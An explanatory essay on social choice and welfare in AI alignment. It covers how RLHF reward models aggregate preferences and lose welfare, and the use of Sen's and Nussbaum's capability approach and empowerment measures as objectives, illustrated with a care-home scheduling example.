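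A model fitted to people's choices can contradict all of them, as a fairly simple example shows. Suppose answers differ in detail and warmth. Most people value the two equally, and the rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth. They compare a long answer (detail 2, warmth 1), a medium one (1 and 1) and a curt one (0 and 0). The majority ranks them long, medium, curt, and the rest rank them in reverse. The long and medium answers differ only in detail, while the medium and curt ones differ in both features. Yet the same share of people prefers the more detailed answer in each pair, so the best fit gives points for detail and none for warmth.

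Adding a near-copy of each answer hardly changes the reward model's fit. The copy of the curt answer is slightly less detailed than the original and warmer by twice as much. Everyone prefers the copy, the majority because it is warmer and the rest because it is less detailed, but the reward model scores it lower than the original.

This failure may matter little with thousands of participants, because they rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, think it matters more when a developer trains on a short list of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. They treat each principle as a voter. The failure would then mean that an answer could get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

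A more flexible reward model doesn't always help. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, Hollender and Kraiczy constructed cases with only three voters in which the best-fitting reward still contradicts a preference all three share. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often a real reward model does this. Changing the data looks more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that comparisons influence the fit more when they are common or involve very different answers. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the differences are all equally large, a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences, though it can still contradict the majority. Real data are unlikely to meet these conditions.

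Others propose changing the rule. Ge and colleagues designed one that meets both conditions, based on how many majority contests each answer wins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates these conditions less often than the standard linear model on synthetic and real data.

Neither condition would help the forty people who strongly prefer B. The sixty disagree with them, so unanimity doesn't apply, and majority consistency requires A to win. To help the forty, we need a standard that takes strength of preference into account.

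### How much welfare the labels can lose

Gölz and colleagues use such a standard, which they call distortion. It is the highest average welfare a model could have achieved, divided by the average welfare it does achieve. In the example, a model that always gives answer A has a distortion of 200/60, or about 3.3. A training method's distortion is the largest such ratio across all possible populations.

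They measure each person's welfare from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and use β (beta) for how reliably people's choices follow it. At β = 5, someone who would get 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person supplies a single comparison, then however many people take part, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

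which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

The proof uses a minority with intense preferences. In a numerical example with β = 5, a fifth of people get a welfare of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other, while the remaining four fifths get 0.1 from every answer except the special one, which gives them 0. When people choose between the special answer and any other, the minority nearly always picks the special one and the majority picks the other only 62% of the time, so the votes split almost exactly in half. Comparisons between any two of the other answers are also ties. The special answer gives two and a half times as much welfare on average as any other, but the labels don't distinguish it from them.

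Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, achieves this limit. Instead of scoring answers, it seeks a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. (It is unrelated to the Nash product, despite the name.) When β is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least twice as bad even without the penalty for moving away from the original model, and with the penalty it can grow exponentially in β.

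In the exponential case, pooled training favours a small minority over the majority. Suppose almost everyone gets 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while one person in 4,000 wants only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. At β = 10, A and B both lose to C almost every time, but the few people who want B give it slightly more wins than A gets, so B ends up with a higher score than A. If the original model hardly ever produces C, the penalty keeps C rare, and training pushes the model towards B, although A gives about 400 times as much welfare on average. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the developer showed people.

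Nash learning avoids that problem, but it does not help the forty people in the first example, because it also picks A when there are two answers and the labels are perfectly consistent.

### Training for groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They fit several reward models instead of one, each for people with similar preferences, and then train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group gets least. They report that this works with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small by today's standards. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing rewards makes training unstable, and training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

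It is also hard to identify the group that gets least. Comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores. A developer could add ten points to every score in one group's reward model, and the model would fit that group's choices just as well, but the group would no longer look badly off. Maximin requires comparing levels between people, and the labels don't provide that information.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) compare what each group gets with the best that any single mix of answers could have done for that group, rather than ranking the groups against each other. They also let the model respond differently to different users. Their method extends Nash learning's limit on distortion from the whole population to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees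 and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

A minority gets this guarantee only if the developer put it on the list. The guarantee is also weaker when fewer people from the group take part. For a group that makes up 1% of users, the developer would need about a hundred times as many participants to make the guarantee as tight as the one for the whole population.

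When everyone has to live with one decision, such as which of two patients gets a kidney, the developer has to weigh their preferences against each other. This isn't necessary when each person can have what they prefer, as with coffee.

### The impact vector

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to see who gains and who loses from such decisions. They describe each choice by how the two options differ. For example, one kidney patient might gain five more years of life than another but have waited two years less. Each person gives every feature a weight. Someone who gives a weight of 1 to each year of life and 0.5 to each year of waiting prefers the first patient by (1 × 5) − (0.5 × 2) = 4.

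A model's impact vector lists, feature by feature, how much more its choices deliver on average than tossing a coin would. In symbols,

ψ = average of α × (p − ½),

where α is the list of differences between the two options in a decision, p is the chance that the model picks the first option, and the average covers all the decisions the model will face. A person's welfare is then the sum of the impacts multiplied by that person's weights. Suppose a model delivers two extra years of life per decision but favours patients who have waited a year less. The person above gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Someone with weights of 0.2 for life and 1 for waiting gets 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and would have done better with a coin.

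Welfare depends on a model's internal parameters in a complicated way, but it is linear in the impact vector, so doubling every impact doubles everyone's gains and losses. The possible impacts also form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two achievable impacts is achievable too. Finding the impact with the highest total welfare is therefore a standard problem in linear optimisation, and exactly one model produces each impact inside the set. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up welfare.

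When the reward model in RLHF fits as well as it can, its choices match the labels on average along every feature. A system that makes choices with the probabilities the reward model predicts therefore has the same impact as one that picks a labeller at random for each decision and does what that person would have done, provided it faces the same mix of decisions in use as in training. A group that supplies few labels is rarely picked, so its preferences rarely decide what the system does.

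### Welfare floors

In the example with answers A and B, the random labeller picks A 60% of the time. The table compares this rule with others. It shows welfare relative to a coin toss, so a negative number means that someone would be better off with the coin.

| Rule | Chance of B | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the higher-scoring answer | 0% | +0.5 | −2.5 | −70 |
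| Follow a random labeller | 40% | +0.1 | −0.5 | −14 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest total with a floor of −0.25 | 75% | −0.25 | +1.25 | +35 |
| Highest total | 100% | −0.5 | +2.5 | +70 |

Both rules based on pooled labels do worse than the coin. Maximising the total helps the forty but leaves each of the sixty worse off by 0.5. A developer who thinks no one should have to lose that much can set a welfare floor.

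In the impact framework, a floor is a linear constraint requiring a person's weights multiplied by the impact vector to be at least some minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising total welfare under such floors is equivalent to maximising a weighted total, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. With a floor of −0.25, each of the sixty counts 3⅓ times as much as before. The two groups then balance exactly, since 60 × 1 × 3⅓ equals 40 × 5, so the model can mix the two answers. The floor halves the total gain, from 70 to 35. Here it protects the majority, who lose when the model maximises the unweighted total.

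A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than they would if decisions were made by coin flip. This is always possible, because the model could choose by coin flip itself. If people disagree and there is only one question to settle, the model can't do anything better without breaking the floor. Over many questions, it should have more room to improve on a coin flip, since people who lose on one question can gain on another that matters more to them. But the floor then applies to each person's average, so it doesn't rule out a very bad result in a single decision.

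The level could instead depend on what each person stands to gain, so that nobody loses more than 5% of what their own ideal model would give them. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who has the authority to set the level.

### Kidneys, food, trolleys and chatbots

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried these rules on four sets of real choices:

- Kidney allocation: respondents made about 400 choices each between patients who differed in expected life gained, years of waiting, elderly dependants, weekly working hours and obesity.
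- Food distribution: 19 people connected with a charity called 412 Food Rescue made 45 choices each about which organisation should get donated food.
- Moral Machine: visitors to an online experiment chose which of two groups a trolley-style accident should spare. The researchers used people who had answered between 100 and 500 times.
- Community Alignment: 2,387 annotators compared answers from language models.

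The next table shows how much of the highest possible total welfare is lost when a randomly chosen participant makes each decision. RLHF would have the same effect if everyone labelled equally often and with perfect consistency. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so a margin of 0.66 means an average split of 83% to 17%.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
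|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses are larger where people are more divided. Four datasets can't establish a general rule, but Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss is small when people's preferences are close together. In theory, the loss could be almost total if a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. They did not find that pattern in these data. In the kidney and food choices, people mostly agreed about which features count in a candidate's favour and disagreed about how much each one counts.

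On the Community Alignment dataset, RLHF, following a randomly chosen participant, and maximising total welfare each left some annotators worse off than choosing responses by coin flip would have. These annotators' preferences, on balance, ran against the model's choices. More consistent labelling widened the gap between those who gained most and those who lost most.

Nobody fell below the floors, but tighter floors lowered average welfare, though Wojtowicz and colleagues don't put a single figure on the loss. They trace it to a small number of annotators who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. Removing one of these people from the data would make everyone else better off.

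Singling people out based on that finding would be risky, because one person's effect on another is hard to measure. When the researchers estimated these effects twice, from random halves of each annotator's answers, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.39, and for Moral Machine it was 0.08. Their model of each Moral Machine participant correctly predicted only 60% of that person's other choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

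### What these welfare numbers measure

The impact framework assumes that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding squared terms, so that, for example, a tenth extra year of life could count for less than the first. Kidney allocation was the only dataset where this improved predictions of people's choices on both of the study's measures. Leaving out the squared terms would have reduced welfare by about 1% there and by at most 4% in the other datasets. An unrecorded feature is a bigger worry, since no weight can make up for it.

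The developer also has to know, at least roughly, which decisions the model will face, because a floor that holds for one mix of questions may fail for another. An annotator who disagrees with the model only about religion might be safely above her floor until users start asking mostly about religion.

The more consistently a person chooses, the larger their weights. Someone who answers the same way every time appears to care a lot, while someone who is tired or torn between two good options appears to care little. But a hesitant participant may have just as much at stake, so the weights alone are not enough to compare one person's gain with another's.

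Finally, these tests measure welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which can differ from well-being. In the kidney data, the researchers measured the respondents' welfare. Respondents gain when the system chooses the patient they would have chosen, and a floor protects them from being overruled too often. The patients' own welfare affects the calculation only through features that respondents may or may not care about.

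## Should an AI aim at what people are able to do and be?

A care service would probably measure welfare by asking residents how satisfied they are. Suppose the third resident has been indoors for so long that she no longer minds. She reports 6 under Timetable A instead of 1. Outings now make her anxious, so her scores under B and C are still 4 and 5.

| Rule | Timetable A | Timetable B | Timetable C | Choice |
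|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26 | 20 | 18 | A |
| Product | 600 | 256 | 210 | A |
| Lowest welfare | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |

Each of the three rules previously chose a different timetable, but now they all choose A because every resident scores highest under it. Giving more priority to the worst off therefore doesn't change the choice, even though the third resident still can't leave home under A.

The third resident has adapted in the way Gabriel described, and philosophers call preferences like hers adaptive preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), Sen's research documented deprived people lowering their expectations as a way of coping. The resident's 6 may be honest, and a hedonist will say that her life has improved. Supporters of the capability approach can accept that she is happy, but they think her claim to help also depends on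 what she is able to do.

### Sen's cheerful disabled man

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, asks how to divide income between two people when one of them is disabled and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. Suppose there is £100 to share, the disabled man's utility is the square root of his income, and the other person's is twice the square root of hers. Total utility is highest when he gets £20 and she gets £80, because up to that point an extra pound raises her utility more than his. Maximising the total therefore gives less money to the person who was already worse off. A rule that helps whoever has the least utility would give him £80 and her £20.

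Rawls instead proposed comparing people by their primary goods, which are all-purpose resources such as rights, opportunities and income. On that measure the man's disability doesn't count, and he gets £50.

Sen then changes the example so that the man is as happy as anyone else, because he has a cheerful temperament, low aspirations, or a consoling religious faith. Suppose this adds about 7 to his utility whatever his income, just enough to match the other person's utility when they split the money equally.

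| Rule | His share if unhappy | His share if cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | £20 | £20 |
| Help whoever has least utility | £80 | £50 |
| Equal resources | £50 | £50 |

Once he is cheerful, neither the rules nor any compromise between them gives him more than half. Sen concludes that if we still think he should have extra money for a wheelchair, the reason is that he lacks a basic capability, the ability to move about. The reason can't be that he is unhappy, that the money would produce the most happiness, or that he has fewer resources than other people. Sen's other examples of basic capabilities are the abilities to meet one's nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in community life.

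Rawls defended leaving such cases aside, arguing that they can distract our moral judgement by arousing pity for people distant from us. Sen answers that hard cases exist and that the problem goes well beyond them, since people's needs vary with their health, climate, work and even body size.

Sen calls equality of basic capabilities only a partial guide to one part of morality, and he doesn't claim that happiness is irrelevant. He also leaves open how to combine capabilities across people. A scheduler could raise the lowest level of capability first or add up everyone's levels, and choosing between these would bring back many of the disputes about sums and priority.

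### Why the same visit gives people different freedoms

Conversion factors determine how much a person can do with a given resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a bicycle, which makes someone more mobile if she has learned to ride (a personal factor), her society lets women cycle (a social factor) and the roads are decent (an environmental factor).

The same applies to a half-hour visit from a carer. For a resident who needs help only with her coat, that is enough time to get to the shops. Another resident, who lives up two flights of stairs in a building without a lift, can barely reach the front door in that time. A scheduler that gives each of them three visits a week provides equal care time but not equal freedom to go out. Fixing the building might help the second resident more than lengthening the visit. London and Heidari, whose account of AI is discussed below,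 make the same point about assistive technology in general.

We also have to look at which capabilities a person can have together. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could either take a job that feeds her children or stay at home and look after them, but not both. A resident whose only visit is long enough for either a bath or a walk has a similar problem on a smaller scale.

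### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum turned the approach into a partial theory of justice. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she explains that her version adds the ideas of human dignity and a threshold, and a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In her view, a government owes every citizen at least a threshold level of each. Her theory leaves open what justice requires above the thresholds.

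In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes a capability as a combination of "internal formation with external possibility". The third resident may need both patient encouragement, before an outing seems like something she could enjoy, and a carer who has time to take her out. Nussbaum (2014) also argues that having capabilities encourages people to hope and prevents pessimistic adaptive preferences from forming. If so, earlier timetables partly caused the resident's score of 6, and a scheduler that relies on it is using evidence that the service helped to create.

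### What an AI system may do to a person

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to say when an AI system's effect on someone is permissible. They describe a way of living as a list of functionings, which they write as

b = f(x; s, c).

Here x stands for the person's resources, c for her characteristics, s for the society she lives in, and f for how she uses her resources. At the moment of choice she can change x and f, but not c or s. Q is the set of all the ways of living she can reach.

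Two parts of Q matter most. Her real freedom, Q*, contains the ways of living in which she reaches a minimum level of every basic capability. Her maximal life plans, M, are the ones that no other available life beats. One life beats another if it serves all her own considered goals at least as well and at least one of them better.

An interaction is anything another person or an AI system does that changes her resources, her characteristics or her social conditions. London and Heidari hold that it is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

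1. It leaves her at least one way of living that reaches every minimum, so Q* is not empty.
2. For each plan in M, it leaves her some life that serves all her goals at least as well.

Suppose a new timetable moves a resident's visits to Sunday mornings. She still eats, washes and gets out of the house, so the timetable meets Condition 1. But if church is central to her life and she can no longer go, the timetable violates Condition 2.

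Adaptive preferences weaken Condition 2, because it depends on the person's own goals. If the third resident has dropped every goal that involves going out, a timetable that confines her to her flat may meet the condition. Condition 1 still protects her, since the minimums do not depend on what she wants.

However, Condition 1 applies only to people who are already above every minimum. For someone below one, London and Heidari add a weaker duty not to set her back further. The result therefore depends on which timetable the service already uses. If it uses Timetable B, switching to A would take away the third resident's only way to go out, which Condition 1 forbids. If it uses A, Condition 1 does not require it to stop. Moving from A to B might violate Condition 2, because the first two residents could lose something central to their lives. London and Heidari designed the model for one person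 at a time, and they leave open how to rank the claims of different people.

### Meaningful benefit

Meeting both conditions makes an interaction at best permissible. London and Heidari think an AI system should also do people some good, and they object that developers often claim a benefit on slight grounds. A smart speaker lets its owner play music without picking up a phone, which is a new option but a trivial one for most people. They count a benefit as meaningful if it does either of two things:

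- It improves the person's real freedom, most importantly by lifting her above a minimum she could not reach before.
- It advances her life plans, by giving her a life she prefers to one of her maximal plans without leaving her worse off by the standard of any of the others.

An AI system that helps someone in early cognitive decline plan meals and shop might do the first if it keeps her healthy and independent, and the second if cooking for friends is one of the things she cares about most.

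The formula for improving real freedom needs a small repair. It requires a life in the new Q* to be better than some life in the old one. A person who was below a minimum had no lives in the old Q*, so the formula, read literally, doesn't count raising her above it as a benefit. London and Heidari make clear in their explanation that they consider such cases the most significant.

### Five ways to fail

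London and Heidari describe five ways an AI system, or a person using one, can wrong somebody. Suppose a man installs a device that monitors his elderly mother at home.

- Unjustified paternalism: she values her privacy above her safety, and he overrides her considered choice for her own good.
- Coercion: he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts the device.
- Deception: he hides how much it records.
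- Exploitation: the manufacturer steers her into paying for services that bring it money and do nothing for her.
- Domination: someone has enough control over her information or circumstances to get her to do what he wants, whatever her own goals are.

London and Heidari use a device like this to illustrate paternalism, coercion and deception. Their examples of exploitation include interfaces that manipulate users into choices they would otherwise avoid, and their example of domination is political misinformation on social media. They treat domination as the general category and the other four as forms of it, though they acknowledge that scholars define these terms differently.

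The mother might report the same satisfaction whether her son had persuaded her, threatened her or lied to her, so a system that measured only her satisfaction could miss the difference.

### Auditing what a design takes for granted

Ratti and Graves (2025) have a more practical aim in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. They want developers to ask which conversion factors a user needs to benefit from a tool, and how the tool's design deals with them.

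Their main example is an American health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The algorithm used spending on a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was, and it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable guide to illness among people who can get care, but someone without insurance or a nearby clinic may be very ill and cost very little. The designers had assumed that everyone who was ill could get treatment equally easily.

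Ratti and Graves then imagine a company that uses AI to choose which patients with diabetes should receive healthy meals. The company might assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave. It might discard scanned paper records because they are full of errors, and so exclude patients from poorer areas whose clinics still use paper. A missing test result could mean that a patient had no transport to the clinic, or that she carefully monitors herself at home.

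Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit to catch such assumptions. The developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages relevant to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages, then discuss design changes with the developers. Ratti and Graves illustrate the audit with an invented company and do not test it on a real one, so it is unclear whether it would find problems that an ordinary check for bias would miss.

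The two accounts could complement each other. Before launch, auditors can find that a care scheduler was designed on the assumption that every resident can manage stairs, without knowing any resident's life plan. London and Heidari's conditions concern whether the system wrongs a particular resident, but applying them requires knowing a good deal about her. London and Heidari do not currently intend anyone to automate their conditions and expect serious ethical and technical obstacles to doing so.

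### Who writes the list?

Nussbaum defends her ten capabilities by arguing that a life without them is too impoverished to be worthy of human dignity. She thinks people with very different beliefs could endorse the list. She leaves it open to revision and allows its details to be decided locally. Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list that theorists have chosen without public discussion. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum replies that capabilities can help us construct a conception of justice only if we say which ones matter most.

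Other philosophers worry about who gets a say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. Some critics say that a ready-made list leaves too little for citizens to decide. One reply is that a philosopher who publishes a list is contributing to a democratic debate, and citizens are free to reject the list.

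This reply works less well for software, because a scheduler applies its list to every resident from the day the service installs it, while a list in a book doesn't bind anyone. The people who write the scheduler's list have more power than a philosopher, so they have a stronger reason to let residents and their families change it.

### Weighing one capability against another

One timetable might give a resident more chances to go out, while another gives her more company. Sen acknowledged in 1979 that combining such capabilities into an index was a serious problem. He thought widely shared preferences would settle some comparisons, and a society's conventions about what is important would have to settle others. Nussbaum rejects trade-offs among her ten capabilities because she thinks more of one cannot make up for too little of another.

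London and Heidari also avoid a single scale and count one life as better only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. This test often gives no answer. If each of ten capabilities were equally likely to be better under either of two timetables, independently of the rest, one timetable would be better on all ten in only about one in 512 comparisons. Real capabilities tend to rise and fall together, so this should happen more often in practice.

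An incomplete ranking can still be useful. Sen argues that we can recognise one arrangement as less unjust than another without a theory of perfect justice. Similarly, a service can rule out any timetable that is worse than another in every respect before its staff discuss the rest. If it wants a full ranking, residents could vote on the weights. Another proposal is to weight each capability by how much it adds to people's satisfaction with life. But residents who no longer miss going out would give it very little weight, which is the problem the capability approach was meant to solve.

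Adding up weighted scores for each capability may be wrong in any case. Someone with nothing to eat gets little from her other capabilities, so their value to her depends on whether she has food.

### When there is not enough for every threshold

Thresholds are most helpful when a service can meet all of them. Suppose every resident needs at least four hours of visits a week. Two residents are one hour short, another is three hours short, and the service has two more hours to give. If it wants as many people as possible to reach the threshold, it will give one hour to each of the first two. If it wants to help the person furthest below, it will give her both hours, and none of the three will reach the threshold. If it wants to reduce the total shortfall, both plans work equally well. The threshold doesn't determine which aim the service should adopt, so the service also needs a rule for aggregation.

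Defenders can reply that a threshold still has a purpose when nobody can meet it. In an article for the *Harvard Human Rights Journal*, Nussbaum starts from what everyone is entitled to and works back to how governments, companies and individuals should share the duties. On this view, when a resident goes without, someone has failed in a duty to them, even if the scheduler did the best it could with two hours. A well-designed scheduler would report the shortfall to whoever sets the budget rather than treat the timetable as a success.

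London and Heidari allow the thresholds to vary with a person's own characteristics, because a profound disability may make a certain level of some capability impossible for her. They do not allow the thresholds to vary with her resources or her society, so a service can't lower a resident's minimum on the grounds that it is short of carers.

### Does the approach license paternalism?

Telling a contented woman that she lacks something important may seem condescending. Sen and Nussbaum usually reply that the aim is to give people capabilities and let them decide whether to use them. On this view, the service should make sure the third resident can go out, and leave her alone if she would rather stay in.

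Exceptions arise when people can't make the choice. With an infant, or someone with advanced dementia, carers have to see that the person is actually well nourished. For competent adults, London and Heidari allow someone to interfere for a person's own good only if four conditions hold:

- the one who interferes knows what the person would choose on reflection, given her own goals;
- she is unaware of some fact that would change her choice;
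- there is no way to tell her in time;
- the interference does not burden her more than the mistake would.

Their example is a man who pulls a distracted friend off a train going the wrong way. A carer who takes the third resident out against her wishes would fail this test, since there is plenty of time to talk to her. London and Heidari think justified cases are rare and that those who interfere will often misjudge what the other person values, so they do not recommend designing AI systems to act paternalistically. They are less concerned about limits that people set for themselves, such as software someone installs before a night out to stop herself sending drunken messages.

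When carers are scarce, even offering one resident an outing can leave less care for others. Timetable B takes two points each from the first two residents to provide a visit that the third may never use for an outing. The service could reduce the waste by asking her each morning and giving the time to someone else if she declines. But after months of refusals, the others might reasonably ask how long the service should keep offering. Nussbaum's emphasis on hope suggests continuing for some time, because a person who has adapted to staying indoors is unlikely to accept the first invitation.

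### How can anyone observe a capability?

Functionings are nearly always easier to measure than capabilities. For example, a scheduler's records might show that a resident has not left home for six weeks, but not whether she could have.

One solution is to check the conversion factors. A service can find out whether the building has a lift, whether the visit is long enough for a walk and whether the carer is trained to push a wheelchair. If any of these is missing, the resident probably can't go out, however content she says she is. If they are all in place, the service can offer an outing and see what she does. If she refuses, she may prefer her own company or may be afraid of falling, so somebody has to ask her. Sen suggested another approach, which is to record each functioning together with the choice behind it, so that "stayed in, having had the chance to go out" is a different entry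 from "stayed in".

Some capabilities also depend on what other people do. If one carer is free on Tuesday afternoon, she could take either of two residents to the park, but each can go only if the other doesn't. A service that assessed the residents separately would record both as able to go out on Tuesday, even though it has the staff to take only one.

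## Can people's capabilities be written as an objective for a machine?

A scheduler can protect the third resident's freedom to leave home only if someone gives it a way to measure that freedom. An obvious start is to count the things she could do. One method for this comes from research on how animals and robots adapt.

### Options measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a goal that would suit almost any creature. They noticed that many of the things creatures pursue give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, and money gives a person more choices. They defined an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information that its actions can carry about what it will sense some steps later:

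E = max MI(A; S).

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and MI is the mutual information between them, meaning how much we learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions.

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A resident who can go to any of four rooms has 2 bits, because one can tell from the room she ends up in which of the four she chose. If a carer wheels her to the lounge whatever she does, she has 0 bits. If she can choose between two rooms but ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits.

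Empowerment doesn't measure whether an ability matters to anyone. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent that lives in the dark and can produce a flash of light. If it can see the flash, its empowerment goes up, even if the flash is useless. Taking the maximum also assumes the agent makes the best possible use of its actions, whereas people may choose the wrong action or not know what their actions will do.

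### From one goal to everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the idea of counting options but define the options by people's possible goals, inspired partly by Sen's capability approach. A goal is any condition that a person might want the world to be in. Their AI system, which they call a robot, estimates how likely a person would be to attain each possible goal if she had it, without trying to learn which goals she actually has. The third resident's score therefore wouldn't fall if she stopped wanting outings.

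The objective is built in layers, starting with one person and one goal. The score C is 1 if she has reached the goal. Otherwise, it is the average score at the next step multiplied by a discount factor δ, which is slightly below 1. If she has an 80% chance of reaching the shops in exactly three steps and otherwise never reaches them, and δ is 0.9, C is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58.

Because these chances depend on what other people do, they account for the fact that the carer can take only one of two residents to the park on Tuesday. Suppose each resident is as likely to want to go as to stay in, and a coin toss decides who goes if both want to. A resident who wants to go then has a 75% chance of going, so the robot would record 0.75 for each resident, whereas assessing them separately would have given 1.

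The next layer adds up one person's scores over all her possible goals to give her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. If ζ (zeta) is 2 and we ignore delay, the resident, who has a 75% chance of getting to the park and can certainly stay in, has log₂(0.75² + 1²), or about 0.64 bits. With a carer to herself, she would have 1 bit.

Several axioms lead to this formula. If relabelling goals changes nothing, a goal whose score stays the same never affects a comparison, and unreachable goals add nothing, then power must depend on a sum with one term per goal. The exponent comes from two more axioms, that reliable options must count for more than unreliable ones and that delaying everything equally must not change which of two situations gives a person more power. For example, someone choosing between two coin tosses that have no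 outcomes in common can get a half chance of any of the four outcomes. With ζ = 1 she would have 1 bit of power, as much as someone with two certain options, but with ζ = 2 she has 0 bits. The logarithm comes from requiring that power over unrelated matters add up. A resident who can choose among three meals and four outings has twelve combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4.

Two of the requirements conflict if we read them literally. Heitzig and Potham require every situation to satisfy at least one of a person's possible goals, and that goal then scores exactly 1. But the axiom about delay concerns situations in which every score has shrunk by the same factor, which is impossible if one score is always 1. The earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids the conflict because it required only that every possible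 course of events fulfil some goal.

The third layer combines everyone's power at one moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

The formula sums over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly it favours those with least power. The axioms resemble those behind the inequality-averse welfare formula, applied to power instead of welfare. Under one added axiom, including an all-powerful person changes nothing. To fix the formula's shape, Heitzig and Potham require either the Pigou–Dalton principle about transfers to the worse off or a rule that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to someone equally powerful. The resulting formula ranks options exactly as the earlier one does when u is a person's effective number of options, 2^I, and γ is 1 + ξ.

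Suppose the first two residents have 16 options each (4 bits) under Timetable A and the third has only one (0 bits). Under Timetable B, the first two have 8 each (3 bits) and the third has 2 (1 bit). The total is higher under A, at 8 bits against 7. But with ξ = 1, P is −0.17 for A and 0.42 for B, so the robot prefers B.

The last two layers combine power over time and across uncertain futures.

| What the layer measures | Formula | What the designer still chooses |
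|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining one goal | C = 1 if attained, otherwise δ × average C at the next step | this simple form, and δ |
| One person's power | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ | ζ, above 1 |
| Everyone's power now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | ξ, above 0 |
| Power over a course of events | T = −log₂ Σ d^t 2^(−ηP) | whether to avoid unevenness over time, η and the discount factor d |
| Long-term power under uncertainty | L = −log₂ of the average of 2^(−ρT) | whether to avoid uncertainty, and ρ |

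In the first layer, the axioms allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham call their choice pragmatic. In each of the last two layers, the axioms allow one form that penalizes variation, one that rewards it and one that is unaffected by it. Heitzig and Potham choose the form that penalizes variation because they want the robot to keep people's power steady and predictable. For example, with η = 1 and no discounting, two moments at 2 bits each score higher than one at 4 bits and one at 0.

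The robot is then more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but it does not always take the best one. A further setting determines how much more likely it is to take an action that is one bit better. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and maximising it fully might drive those aspects to terrible levels.

### Protecting one person's last choice

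The third layer limits the sacrifice of one person for others. Suppose k + 1 people each have 1 bit of power, which is a choice between two options. A policy would leave one person with no choice, or 0 bits, and give the other k people as much power as we like.

Before the change, each person contributes 2^(−ξ) to the sum, so the total is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person with no choice contributes 1, and the others contribute something above zero however powerful they become. The total is therefore above 1. A larger sum means a lower P, so the policy makes things worse whenever (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, which is the same as

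k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 version, one other person's gains cannot outweigh the loss of a person's last choice. With ξ = 3, the gains of seven others cannot outweigh it. To protect that choice against the gains of a million others, ξ must be about 20, and for eight billion others it must be about 33.

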